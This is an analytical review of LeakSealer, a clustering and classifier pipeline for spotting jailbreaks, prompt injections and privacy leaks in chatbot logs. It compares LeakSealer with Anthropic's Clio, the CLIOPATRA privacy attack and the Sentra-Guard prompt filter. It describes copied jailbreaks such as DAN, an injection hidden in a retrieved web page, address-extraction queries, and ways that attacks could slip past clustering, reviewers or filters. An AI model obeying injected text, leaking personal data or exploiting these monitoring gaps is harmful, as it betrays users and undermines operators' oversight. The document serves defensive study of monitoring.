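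Even someone who knew nothing about the service could see from the map that people used it for mathematics, programming, tourism in Montreal and questions about annual leave. But three clusters contain 71% of all records, and their keywords may be misleading. Judging by the keywords, 17% of the records are about bathroom taps, but it is unlikely that 17% of users asked about them. One user may have sent hundreds of product descriptions through a script, or the exemplar may represent only a small part of a much broader cluster. The analyst has to read some of the records to find out, and would need account data to confirm that a single user sent them.

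According to Panebianco and colleagues, cluster 14 contains jailbreak attempts that seek answers about criminal activity. However, the keywords "logic", "puzzle" and "riddle" could also come from murder mysteries that people use to test a model's reasoning. A reviewer would label the cluster as a violation in the first case and as safe in the second. The keywords give an analyst reason to read this cluster before the one about calculus, but they cannot show that all 41 conversations have the same purpose or that the model gave a harmful answer to any of them.

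Whether to block cluster 17 depends even more on the operator. Furries are fans of animal characters with human traits, and Panebianco and colleagues treat the word as a sign of conversations that most providers would not allow. The other four keywords would fit a polite question about a fan convention. The operator of a children's homework tutor might want to block the subject anyway, but the operator of a travel service might allow it in order to sell tickets to the convention.

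The interpretation of cluster 21, the largest, is the most doubtful. Panebianco and colleagues describe it as a clear attempt to obtain information about individuals. Yet it contains 40% of the records, and apart from a person's name its keywords are so general that they could describe almost any conversation. About 8% of ToxicChat is malicious, which would be roughly 400 records in this half. Even if all of them were in cluster 21, four-fifths of the cluster would be safe. This estimate is not conclusive, because ToxicChat's labels cover toxic content and jailbreaks but not attempts to find out about people. Still, cluster 21 is more plausibly a catch-all with a few such attempts near its core than a sign that two in every five users were seeking information about someone.

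In the table, "redacted" replaces a real person's name, which Panebianco and colleagues removed from the keywords before publication. LeakSealer's report can therefore expose personal details, so the operator has to restrict access to it, as it does for the log.

The number of outliers is close to the expected number of malicious records, but they may not be the same records. Of the three outliers listed on the published map, one is about a sloth comic and another is about a winter forest seen from the air. Panebianco and colleagues state that other outliers have keywords typical of unsafe content. Clusters 14 and 17 contain only 53 records in total, so even if all 53 were attacks, most of the roughly 400 malicious records would have to be among the outliers or in clusters with harmless or vague keywords.

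### Clio, a similar system built for privacy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, clusters conversations to learn from them without employees reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Clio computes an embedding of each answer, groups similar answers, and has another model write a title and summary for each group. Analysts explore the summaries on a map. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, employees have no access to the raw conversations when Clio is used for this kind of aggregate research.

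Analysts can change how conversations are grouped by changing the question in the first step. A question about the task puts conversations about the same task together even when the wording or language differs, while asking whether the user seemed frustrated produces different groups from the same conversations. LeakSealer lacks this control because it clusters the raw text, so its embedding model determines what counts as similar.

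Clio's clustering algorithm, k-means, is also simpler. The analyst chooses the number of clusters. K-means then assigns each record to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats both steps until little changes. Every record ends up in a cluster, so there are no outliers. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, even though a model reads every one. LeakSealer's saving on model calls therefore matters less in the static stage than in the dynamic stage, where each call also delays an answer.

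Clio protects privacy in four ways. The first model leaves private details out of its answers, and the second leaves them out of its summaries. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. The minimum sizes protect privacy but conflict with the aims of security, because a single strange conversation is both the most likely to identify someone and the kind that LeakSealer passes to a reviewer as an outlier. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse.

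Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently for safety investigations. It switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. One such run found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Investigators needed account data to confirm that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic then removed them. This is the best evidence here for grouping conversations, since no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules and a filter that judged each one separately would have had no basis for flagging any of them.

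Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. For each cluster, they compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with another model's rating of how worrying those conversations were. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, probably because résumés contain so many personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed their characters' fighting ability. They also showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An operator could use LeakSealer's clusters in the same way to find out which customers its filter wrongly flags. The other model's ratings can also be wrong, so a person would still have to check the disagreements.

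Anthropic opened its clustering system to researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a badly worded question could lead the system to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying text. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

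Anthropic's guidance for these researchers also applies to LeakSealer's keywords. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), cluster labels tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, partly because Clio's instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. For example, ordinary legal guidance could be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". In an earlier check of topic descriptions only, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each is placed in a single cluster.

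Anthropic also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. This makes it harder to follow an attack from month to month by repeating the analysis, which is one of the advantages LeakSealer claims. UMAP is partly random too, and new records can change the clusters that HDBSCAN finds. If a cluster of jailbreaks has 41 records in March and 60 in April, the attack may have become more common, or the cluster's boundary may have moved. The operator can tell which by running both months through the pipeline together and comparing how many records each month has in the same cluster.

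Clio's privacy protections are in dispute. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to release. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) added their own conversations to a local copy of Clio, which let them recover medical details from other, artificial conversations. They succeeded in up to 65% of cases in small samples, depending on the model that ran Clio. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the share fell to 2%.

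Anthropic considers such an attack far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker would not know when a study was sampling conversations and most of the planted conversations would probably not be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn the details of a study in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not consider this. They have shown that several layers of model-based redaction can fail together, but not that an outsider could make this happen in Anthropic's live system. LeakSealer has fewer such protections because it shows reviewers complete conversations by design. An operator that wanted to share its usage map more widely would need safeguards that LeakSealer does not provide.

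### Do attacks form groups?

Panebianco and colleagues expect prompt injections and leaks to appear either as outliers or in groups with similar prompting patterns. This is hard to disprove, because HDBSCAN makes every record either an outlier or a member of a cluster, and members of a cluster are similar in some respect. The operator needs attacks to share clusters mainly with other attacks, so that a reviewer can judge hundreds of them by reading a few. If attacks share clusters with ordinary conversations, the few records the reviewer reads may all be harmless.

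Some attacks should form their own clusters because people copy jailbreaks such as DAN from one another. The long shared text brings the conversations' embeddings close together even when the requests at the end differ. Clio, for example, found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play.

Other attacks look like ordinary use, because people with different aims can ask the same question. A customer who has forgotten which address she gave the shop and a stranger who wants to find her may type the same words. If the assistant answers both, the two records have the same text and so the same fingerprint, although only one is a violation. Indirect injection is even harder to separate from ordinary use. When someone asks an assistant to summarise the recipe page with the hidden advertisement, the query looks like any other request for a summary. The planted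 instruction is in the retrieved page, which LeakSealer leaves out of the embedding, so the only trace is a sentence about flour in the answer.

LeakSealer's results on ToxicChat partly support the premise. When each cluster took the majority label of its exemplars, the static stage found 75% of the malicious records, and 79% of the records it flagged were malicious. The attacks were therefore spread very unevenly across the clusters. But a quarter of them were in clusters whose exemplars were mostly safe, where a reviewer would have had no reason to look further. The 75% also includes outliers, because LeakSealer treats each one as a cluster of one and labels it individually. A malicious outlier therefore counts as found even though it resembled no other record. Without a separate count for outliers, it is unclear how much of the 75% came from grouping and how much from inspecting records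 individually.

The PII data set is a harder test of whether clusters can separate harmful from harmless conversations on the same subject. Panebianco and colleagues collected its conversations from a system that searched one database of invented e-mails, invoices, prescriptions and other documents. A person judged whether each answer leaked anything, so two conversations about the same kind of invoice can have different labels. The static stage found 88% of the leaks, but about a third of the records it flagged were not leaks. This may be because a record's cluster depended more on its subject than on whether the answer leaked, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

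An operator could try to group conversations by intent with Clio's first step. A model would read each conversation, describe what the user seemed to want, and pass that description to the clustering algorithm. This might separate murder mysteries from requests for help with a murder. It would not separate the customer from the stranger, because their words are identical. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot reliably determine a user's intentions.

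It would also mean that a language model read every attacker's text. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, found that text planted in evidence in criminal investigations can mislead a language model that reads it. Investigators give the model a copy of the evidence, which protects the original but not the model's conclusions. LeakSealer is less exposed than a system in which a model reads everything, because Llama 3.1 sees only exemplars and outliers, and the keywords it produces do not affect the classifier. But misleading keywords could make a group of attacks look dull enough for a busy analyst to skip, so reviewers need to read the exemplars themselves before deciding that a group is safe.

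## Human review: which conversations people see and how their labels spread

LeakSealer shows a reviewer every outlier and the exemplars of each cluster. The reviewer decides whether each of these records complies with the operator's usage policy, and the program spreads those decisions to the unread records. Panebianco and colleagues base their case for a human reviewer on their definition of a leak.

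### Why a list of secrets is not enough

Let *I* be the set of all personal attributes, such as names, addresses and identification numbers, and let π(*d*) be the attributes in a retrieved document *d*. An answer *a* leaks if

$$\exists\, \pi \in I:\ \pi \in \pi(d)\ \wedge\ \pi \in a.$$

The privacy risk *R* is a sum over the same set. Panebianco and colleagues rule out a fixed filter, which would search each answer for the members of *I*, because the operator knows only some of those members.

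A shop knows more of *I* than this suggests. Its customer database lists every address, so a program could compare each answer with the database and catch the home address copied from an invoice. But the database would not cover personal details in free text. For example, when Panebianco and colleagues generated e-mails for their PII data set, their program requested a password 8% of the time and details about a relative 10% of the time.

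Even a complete list would not settle every case. In one of the examples that Panebianco and colleagues gave their LLM judges, a user asks who runs Orion Tech Solutions, and the model finds the name John Anderson in an organisation chart. The name is a personal attribute that appears in both the document and the answer, so this counts as a leak under the definition. But the example is labelled "safe" because a chief executive's name is public. The operator could take "John Anderson" off the list, but the filter would then also let through a prescription for a patient with the same name.

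The definition also goes wrong when an answer repeats details from the question. Suppose a stranger asks where Jacquline Fernandez lives, and the model replies that it cannot share Jacquline Fernandez's address. Her name is in both the retrieved invoice and the answer, so the definition counts this refusal as a leak. The person who labelled the PII data set avoided the problem by counting only answers that added to what the question already said. A fixed filter could imitate this rule by ignoring any attribute that appears in the question. But if the stranger asks whether she lives at 14 Mill Lane and the model says yes, the filter would miss the leak, because the answer confirms her address without containing it.

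Some leaks contain none of the listed attributes. In another worked example, a user asks what two named colleagues discussed by e-mail, and the model summarises their conversation about an internal audit. The user supplied the only names in the exchange, but the label is "unsafe" because the colleagues' conversation was private. Whether an answer is a leak therefore depends on the person, the question and what the operator has published. This is a stronger argument for human judgement than the one Panebianco and colleagues make, although a person could also apply that judgement by writing detailed rules instead of labelling conversations.

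### One verdict for a whole cluster

Label propagation gives every record in a cluster the verdict on its exemplars. HDBSCAN can return several exemplars per cluster, and the reviewer may find some safe and others unsafe, so LeakSealer needs a rule for split verdicts. The threshold γ (gamma) is the share of unsafe exemplars needed to call the whole cluster unsafe. If cluster *j* has *n* exemplars, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for an unsafe exemplar and 0 for a safe one, the cluster is unsafe when

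$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \geq \gamma.$$

Cluster 14 of the ToxicChat map has 41 records, which could be jailbreaks, murder mysteries or both. Suppose 16 of them are attacks and the cluster has five exemplars. If the reviewer finds that two exemplars are disguised requests for help with a crime and three are genuine murder mysteries, the unsafe share is 0.4.

| γ | Label for all 41 records | Attacks found | Mysteries wrongly flagged |
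|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Unsafe | 16 of 16 | 25 of 25 |
| 0.5 | Safe | 0 of 16 | 0 of 25 |

No value of γ separates the attacks from the mysteries, because the whole cluster gets the same label. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that murder mysteries are violations if γ is 0.3, or that this kind of attack is safe if γ is 0.5.

Panebianco and colleagues' main results use a majority vote among the exemplars, equivalent to a γ of about 0.5. They also vary γ to show how precision and recall trade off. The threshold has no effect on an outlier, which is its own only exemplar, or on a cluster with a single exemplar, because the unsafe share is then either 0 or 1.

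Exemplars represented their clusters well. On the PII data set, the exemplars' majority label was correct for 75% of records. The majority label of all the records in each cluster would have been correct for 77%, a figure called purity, which is the best that any single label per cluster can achieve. Choosing better exemplars would therefore have gained at most two percentage points. Almost all the errors came from clusters that mixed leaks with harmless answers, and a reviewer cannot fix those errors with one label per cluster.

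### What the reviewer reads

Panebianco and colleagues do not report how many records a reviewer would have to read, so the figures in this part are estimates calculated from their ToxicChat map. With one exemplar per cluster, the reviewer would read 22 exemplars and 393 outliers, or 415 of the 5,083 records (8.2%). Outliers make up 95% of those 415 records. If HDBSCAN returned ten exemplars per cluster, the total would rise to 613 records, or 12% of the log.

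At one minute per record, 415 records take about seven hours to read. Reading time grows mainly with the number of outliers. A log of 100,000 conversations with the same share of outliers would have about 7,700, which would take more than three working weeks to read. The operator can change HDBSCAN's settings to produce fewer outliers, but unusual conversations may then end up in clusters where nobody reads them.

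The 22 cluster verdicts take far less time and determine the labels of many more records, 4,690 in total. A wrong verdict on the largest cluster would mislabel 2,048 records, or 40% of the log. If a reviewer gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random, 5% of the log is mislabeled on average, whether the reviewer judges clusters or reads every record. But errors on individual records would be scattered across the log, whereas label propagation creates a 5% chance of mislabeling 40% of it at once.

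Reading more exemplars from the largest clusters takes little extra work and protects against random labelling errors. With five exemplars and a majority vote, the chance that such errors reverse the label on a uniform cluster falls from 5% to about 0.1%. But if γ is so low that one exemplar labelled unsafe out of five is enough to label the whole cluster unsafe, the same reviewer would mislabel an entirely safe cluster 23% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, so extra exemplars would not help a reviewer who has misunderstood the policy.

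A reviewer could easily share Panebianco and colleagues' doubtful reading of the largest cluster and mark all 2,048 of its records as violations. Because the whole log contains only about 400 malicious records, the static stage's accuracy could then be at most about 68%.

The reported accuracy is 96%, but no human reviewer took part in the tests. The tests used each data set's true labels in place of a reviewer's decisions, so they did not account for reviewers misreading records, getting tired or disagreeing with the policy. One evaluator labeled the PII data set, so nobody knows how often a second person would have judged the answers differently.

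Some of ToxicChat's labels come from an automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective API. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, treated 4,668 records with very low scores as non-toxic without human labelling, which saved about 60% of the labelling work. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic records, which they judged acceptable. They evaluated their own detectors only on records that people had labelled, whereas Panebianco and colleagues used the complete data set.

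### Typical cases or doubtful ones

In active learning, a classifier scores the unlabelled records, a person labels those with the least certain scores, and the classifier trains again with the new labels. In the shop's log, a record of a customer asking for the address on her sister's order might get an uncertain score, and a reviewer would then see it. LeakSealer would show a reviewer this record only if it were an exemplar or an outlier.

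Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that the better rule depends on how many labels the operator can afford. Their model divides the data into an easy region, which contains a share *p* of it, and a hard region in which each label teaches the classifier less. With *m*₁ labels in the easy region and *m*₂ in the hard one, one version of the model has an error of

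$$E = p\,e^{-m_1} + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha m_2}.$$

They set *p* = 0.8 and α = 0.1, so labels in the hard region are a tenth as effective. Starting from a random sample of *m* labels, a little extra labelling reduces the error at a rate of 0.8*e*^(−0.8*m*) in the easy region and 0.02*e*^(−0.02*m*) in the hard one. At *m* = 1, extra labels in the easy region help 18 times as much as those in the hard one. The two rates are equal at about *m* = 4.7, and by *m* = 10 extra labels in the hard region help about 60 times as much. The exact crossover applies only to this toy model, but Hacohen and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained neural networks on images.

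TypiClust, Hacohen and colleagues' method for small labelling budgets, closely resembles LeakSealer's way of choosing exemplars. It groups the data into clusters and selects a record from the densest part of each. With only ten labelled pictures chosen this way from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, a classifier that also learned from the unlabelled pictures reached 93.2% accuracy. They report this as a 39.4% improvement over choosing the ten at random. They also explain that selecting records by uncertainty works poorly at the start because a classifier trained on few labels estimates its uncertainty poorly.

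This supports LeakSealer's use of exemplars on a first run, when it has no classifier, but not spending 95% of the reviewer's labels on outliers, which TypiClust would avoid. The better reason to read outliers is to find out whether any are attacks. The image results may not transfer fully to conversations, because attacks are rare, whereas collections such as CIFAR-10 have equal numbers of pictures in each class.

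Reviewing outliers does not replace reviewing doubtful cases. An outlier lies far from other records, but the classifier may still label it with high confidence. A leak among hundreds of ordinary invoice questions may lie close to the classifier's decision boundary but in the middle of a cluster, where LeakSealer would not show it to any reviewer.

OpenAI combined several sampling rules when it built its moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes three parallel samples of production traffic, one drawn at random, one from records with high scores for a forbidden category, and one from records with scores closest to 0.5. This active learning found up to 22 times as many examples of rare categories as random sampling alone. In OpenAI's traffic, 0.04% of prompts included self-harm and 0.017% included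 hateful threats. At those rates, a log the size of the ToxicChat map would contain about two prompts with self-harm and one with hateful threats, too few to form a cluster.

Markov and colleagues also prevented the largest groups from dominating the sample. They weighted each group of records with the same metadata by the square root of its size. If all 882 records about bathroom taps had come from one source and all 12 about furries from another, this rule would reduce the ratio between them from about 74:1 to about 9:1.

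*AICompanionBench* (2026), a data set for testing safety judges on conversations with AI companions, used disagreement between models to measure doubt. Three language models screened 43,851 conversations, and three more checked the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged. People then reviewed 1,595 conversations that four of the six models had labeled unsafe and 700 that five or six had, about 5% of the total. No person checked the 35,185 conversations that fewer than two of the first three models had flagged, so any harm the models missed there would have stayed hidden.

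Random samples protect against this. If a reviewer reads 30 random records from LeakSealer's largest cluster and finds no violation, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the cluster's records are violations. The cluster could still contain almost 200 violations, but 30 exemplars would not support even this estimate, because they all come from the dense core. After a first run with exemplars, an operator would therefore benefit from adding doubtful and random records to the reviewer's queue.

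### How often reviewers disagree

The four researchers who labelled ToxicChat agreed on 96.11% of a trial set of 720 records. That left about 28 disagreements in a set with only 52 toxic records (7.22%). If the agreement figure is an average over pairs of researchers, it can be compared with the 87% agreement expected from two people who each flagged 7.22% of records at random. By that comparison, the researchers achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over chance. Lin and colleagues then had two people review each record and settled all conflicts by discussion, whereas LeakSealer's algorithm uses a single verdict.

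Crowd workers did much worse in *Just Say No* (2021), a study of offensive chatbot replies whose data set has the confusingly similar name ToxiChat. Pairs of workers agreed on 82.8% of labels for offensiveness, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.42. Alpha was lower for chatbots' replies than for people's, probably because more of the chatbots' replies were incoherent.

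More detailed instructions help only up to a point. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave people and language models the same written policies, one of them more than 300 lines long. They compared how often three people disagreed with one another about whether a user intended harm with how often three models did.

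| Category | Not unanimous per 1,000, people | Not unanimous per 1,000, models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, found that people often chose a neighbouring category instead of judging each policy separately, and flagged conversations that merely sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target. They conclude that people should write the policy and models should apply it. This is the most direct challenge to LeakSealer's design, in which the operator's judgement reaches the filter through labels on conversations instead of through a written policy.

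But models can agree with one another and still be wrong, and they don't always agree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public data set. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on computer logs from 51 scenarios. The models often identified stolen data correctly, but on other tasks they frequently mistook harmless activity for attacks, apparently because they treated unusual names and high volumes of activity as suspicious. A model with the same bias when labeling conversations would raise many false alarms in a queue made up almost entirely of unusual records, such as LeakSealer's outliers.

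Reviewers disagree in some cases because a single label has to cover both the user's intent and the content of the conversation. Berlin and Swanda label intent separately from harmful content. An attack that the model refused has harmful intent but no harmful content, while a summary that repeats abuse from a web page may have harmful content without harmful intent. LeakSealer has only one label, so two careful reviewers may label such conversations differently. An operator that wants to block leaks and also find repeat attackers would need both labels.

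Doubtful cases are also the hardest for people to judge. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each item against a written rule. Individual annotators matched the data set's label 88.1% of the time on simple harmful queries but only 72.6% on answers written to lie near the policy's boundary. A language model produced those labels, so the annotators may sometimes have been right when they disagreed. Still, active learning sends reviewers many such cases, so an operator who uses it should have more than one person judge each of them.

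To audit human labels, Markov and colleagues had auditors check ten records per category that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored as likely violations. They rejected overall agreement as a measure because it can be very high when most records are harmless. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to check the other half's labels. If auditors found errors in more than 30% of a sample of the labels that differed from the model's predictions, annotators relabelled all the records where the two differed. An operator could apply the same check to LeakSealer's propagated labels, which would expose some errors that reviewers miss when they see only exemplars.

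### Fatigue and trust in the machine

Security teams have long reviewed queues in which almost everything is harmless. In one security operations centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, according to a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. They define alert fatigue as occurring when one or more of three quantities exceeds what the centre can tolerate: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy *Q* during a shift, Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*). Analysts cope by suppressing whole types of alert, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on a tool's score, and attackers can exploit the resulting gaps.

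Grouping can reduce this burden. In DeepCASE, a system that Ndichu and colleagues review, analysts label clusters of similar event sequences instead of single events. This cut their workload by 90.53%, close to the 92% saving implied by LeakSealer's map. DeepCASE's evaluation used real company data and included analysts, so it is better evidence that grouping reduces work than a test with a simulated reviewer. However, security events are more repetitive than conversations, and LeakSealer's reviewer still has to read a long list of unrelated outliers one by one. An operator could add records with known labels to the queue to measure whether the reviewer's accuracy falls during a session.

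LeakSealer's keywords could also influence the reviewer. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A reviewer who sees "murder" beside an exemplar may therefore mark it as unsafe without checking whether it is a riddle. Hiding the keywords until the reviewer has given a verdict would prevent this.

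The size of the effect varies. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the American public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets' training did not make them similarly willing to follow correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because they had a reason to check the machine's advice. So a shop's own privacy staff may be less prone to automation bias than crowd workers, at least while the queue is short enough for them to read each record carefully.

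Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to override the system. The article would not normally apply to a shop's assistant, but its standard helps in judging what LeakSealer means by "human-in-the-loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses that term for a person who approves each decision, for example by confirming an agent's payment before it goes through. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance.

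By these definitions, LeakSealer's reviewer is closest to being over the loop, because the reviewer's labels shape the filter, which then classifies new conversations without human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overseers need the authority to override a system without harming their careers, and they lack it if their employer judges them by how many cases they process. LeakSealer's algorithm has no step for a reviewer to overturn the filter's decision on a live conversation. A customer whose harmless question is blocked must therefore wait for the next round of labelling, unless the operator adds a procedure for overriding the filter.

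## The runtime filter: judging new conversations

After label propagation, every stored conversation has a label. LeakSealer's dynamic stage trains a classifier on these labels and runs it on each new exchange before the customer sees the answer.

### Training the classifier

The classifier learns to predict a record's label from its semantic fingerprint, the 50 numbers that PCA produces. Panebianco and colleagues consider four standard types of classifier. K-nearest neighbours (k-NN) finds the stored records closest to a new one and computes the fraction that are leaks, so a conversation with four leaks among its five nearest neighbours scores 0.8. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between safe and malicious records. A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the log and averages their predictions. XGBoost builds trees one at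 a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Each type has settings, such as the number of neighbours that vote. An operator could try many combinations of type and settings, test each on records left out of training, and keep the one with the best score. That score would overstate how well the combination works on new conversations, because a few combinations will do well by luck.

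Nested cross-validation avoids this by testing the chosen combination on records that were not used to choose it. For example, the operator divides the log into five parts and sets one aside. It compares all the combinations on the other four parts, picks the best and scores it on the fifth. It then repeats this with each of the other parts set aside. With 40 combinations and three rounds of training and testing for each, the five repetitions take about 600 training runs, which is practical because each record is only 50 numbers long. Panebianco and colleagues do not say which type performed best.

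Scores based on propagated labels measure how well a classifier reproduces those labels, including the wrong ones. For example, if label propagation has marked the whole murder cluster as unsafe, the best-scoring classifier may be the one that flags genuine mysteries most reliably. To avoid this, the operator can score the candidate classifiers on a random sample of records that a person has read.

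Near-copies can also inflate the scores. If one user's script produced hundreds of similar product descriptions, some will end up in the training data and others in the test data, and k-NN can do well just by matching them. Keeping all of an account's conversations in the same set prevents this.

### Why the filter leaves out UMAP

The classifier uses PCA's 50 numbers because Panebianco and colleagues hold that UMAP cannot be applied directly to new data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a survey, gives this some support, describing the addition of new data to maps of this kind as "not straightforward". But UMAP's software can do it, at least approximately. According to *Extendable and invertible manifold learning with geometry regularized autoencoders* (2020), it first places a new record according to its similarity to the old ones, then adjusts its position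 step by step, using the old records as fixed references.

The umap-learn documentation demonstrates this on a filter-like task. In *Transforming New Data with UMAP*, the program builds a map from three-quarters of a set of handwritten digits and places the remaining quarter on it in about a third of a second. An SVM and a k-NN classifier trained on the map each identify 98% of the new digits correctly. The k-NN classifier does just as well without UMAP, so the example shows that the method is feasible but not that it improves accuracy. For operators who need more speed, *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) presents a variant that trains a neural network to compute a new record's position directly.

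A better reason to leave UMAP out is that it can misplace kinds of data that were missing when the map was built. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* demonstrates this by building a map from digits that include no 2s, then placing 2s on it. Many of them land on top of other digits. Parametric UMAP has a similar problem until it is retrained with the new digit. In a filter, a new kind of attack could likewise land among ordinary delivery questions, and the classifier would confidently label it safe.

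PCA applies one fixed formula to every record and does not pull new records towards old ones. An unfamiliar conversation can therefore land far from everything in the log, unless its unusual features lie in the directions that PCA discarded. Leaving out UMAP was sensible, although the stated reason is wrong.

### From request to verdict

Suppose a stranger asks the shop's assistant for another customer's phone number. The assistant finds an invoice, and the model drafts an answer that includes the number. The server holds the draft back and joins it to the question. The filter computes the semantic fingerprint of the joined text, using the average embedding and PCA matrix saved from training. The classifier then turns the fingerprint into a score of, say, 0.9. This is above the operator's threshold, so the server sends a standard refusal instead of the draft.

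Panebianco and colleagues add that the operator can learn more about a request from the cluster it resembles. Their algorithm has no step for finding this cluster, and the filter never computes the ten UMAP dimensions in which HDBSCAN formed the clusters. The operator could instead look up the nearest stored records in the 50 PCA dimensions and read the keywords of their clusters.

The filter judges the query and answer together, so it runs only after the model has answered. It can keep the phone number from the stranger, but the operator still pays for the search and the answer. An attacker can therefore cost the operator money by sending thousands of requests, even if the filter blocks them all.

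The filter also delays ordinary answers. Most chat services stream text to the user as the model writes it, but LeakSealer needs the complete answer. If the model takes ten seconds to write one, a user who could have started reading after one second now has to wait more than ten. The operator could check the answer every few sentences and release it in pieces, but the classifier learned from complete answers, and half an answer may have a different embedding. The operator would need to train the filter on partial answers too, and could not take back a released sentence if the next one showed that it should have been blocked.

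The operator also has to decide whether a conversation counts as unsafe when the model refuses an attack. Panebianco and colleagues gave their LLM judges different criteria for different data sets. The judges were to label a ToxicChat conversation unsafe if either the question or the answer broke the rules, but a conversation from the PII data safe if the model had refused. The second criterion suits a filter that withholds answers, because sending a refusal does no harm.

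### Sentra-Guard, a filter that reads prompts

Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, describe a filter that can stop an attack before the protected model runs. It first translates the prompt into English, so that an attack in Hindi can be compared with known attacks in English. It then runs three checks in parallel:

- A search program computes the prompt's embedding and finds the most similar prompts in an index of known harmful and safe examples. A further program turns the comparison into a score.
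- A language model trained on labelled attacks estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful.
- A zero-shot classifier, which has had no training on attacks, estimates whether "harmful" or "safe" describes the prompt better. It uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Sentra-Guard combines the three scores into a weighted total and blocks the prompt if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a prompt scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 on the three checks, each weight is one third, and the threshold is 0.6. The total is 0.5, which is too low to block the prompt, but the scores conflict, so it goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer finds it harmful, Sentra-Guard blocks it, saves it for later training and adds it to the index, so that similar prompts will have a known attack as a neighbour.

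In Sentra-Guard's published algorithm, reviewers see only prompts that score below the threshold, so they can block a prompt the filter would have let through but cannot unblock a harmless one. In testing, Sentra-Guard wrongly flagged seven harmless prompts, all of which contained technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory instrument. Prompts like these could reach a reviewer only if doubtful scores just above the threshold also went to review. The paper's text suggests that they do, but its algorithm does not allow it.

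Sentra-Guard cuts each prompt to 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, at least for the trained classifier. The paper's example jailbreak is longer than this. It asks for a scene from a thriller about stolen bank details, and the cut would fall at about where the request for technical steps begins.

Sentra-Guard would need to check answers as well as prompts to catch leaks that follow from ordinary questions. Hasan and colleagues claim it can check both together, but their algorithm takes only a prompt, and they list monitoring during generation as future work.

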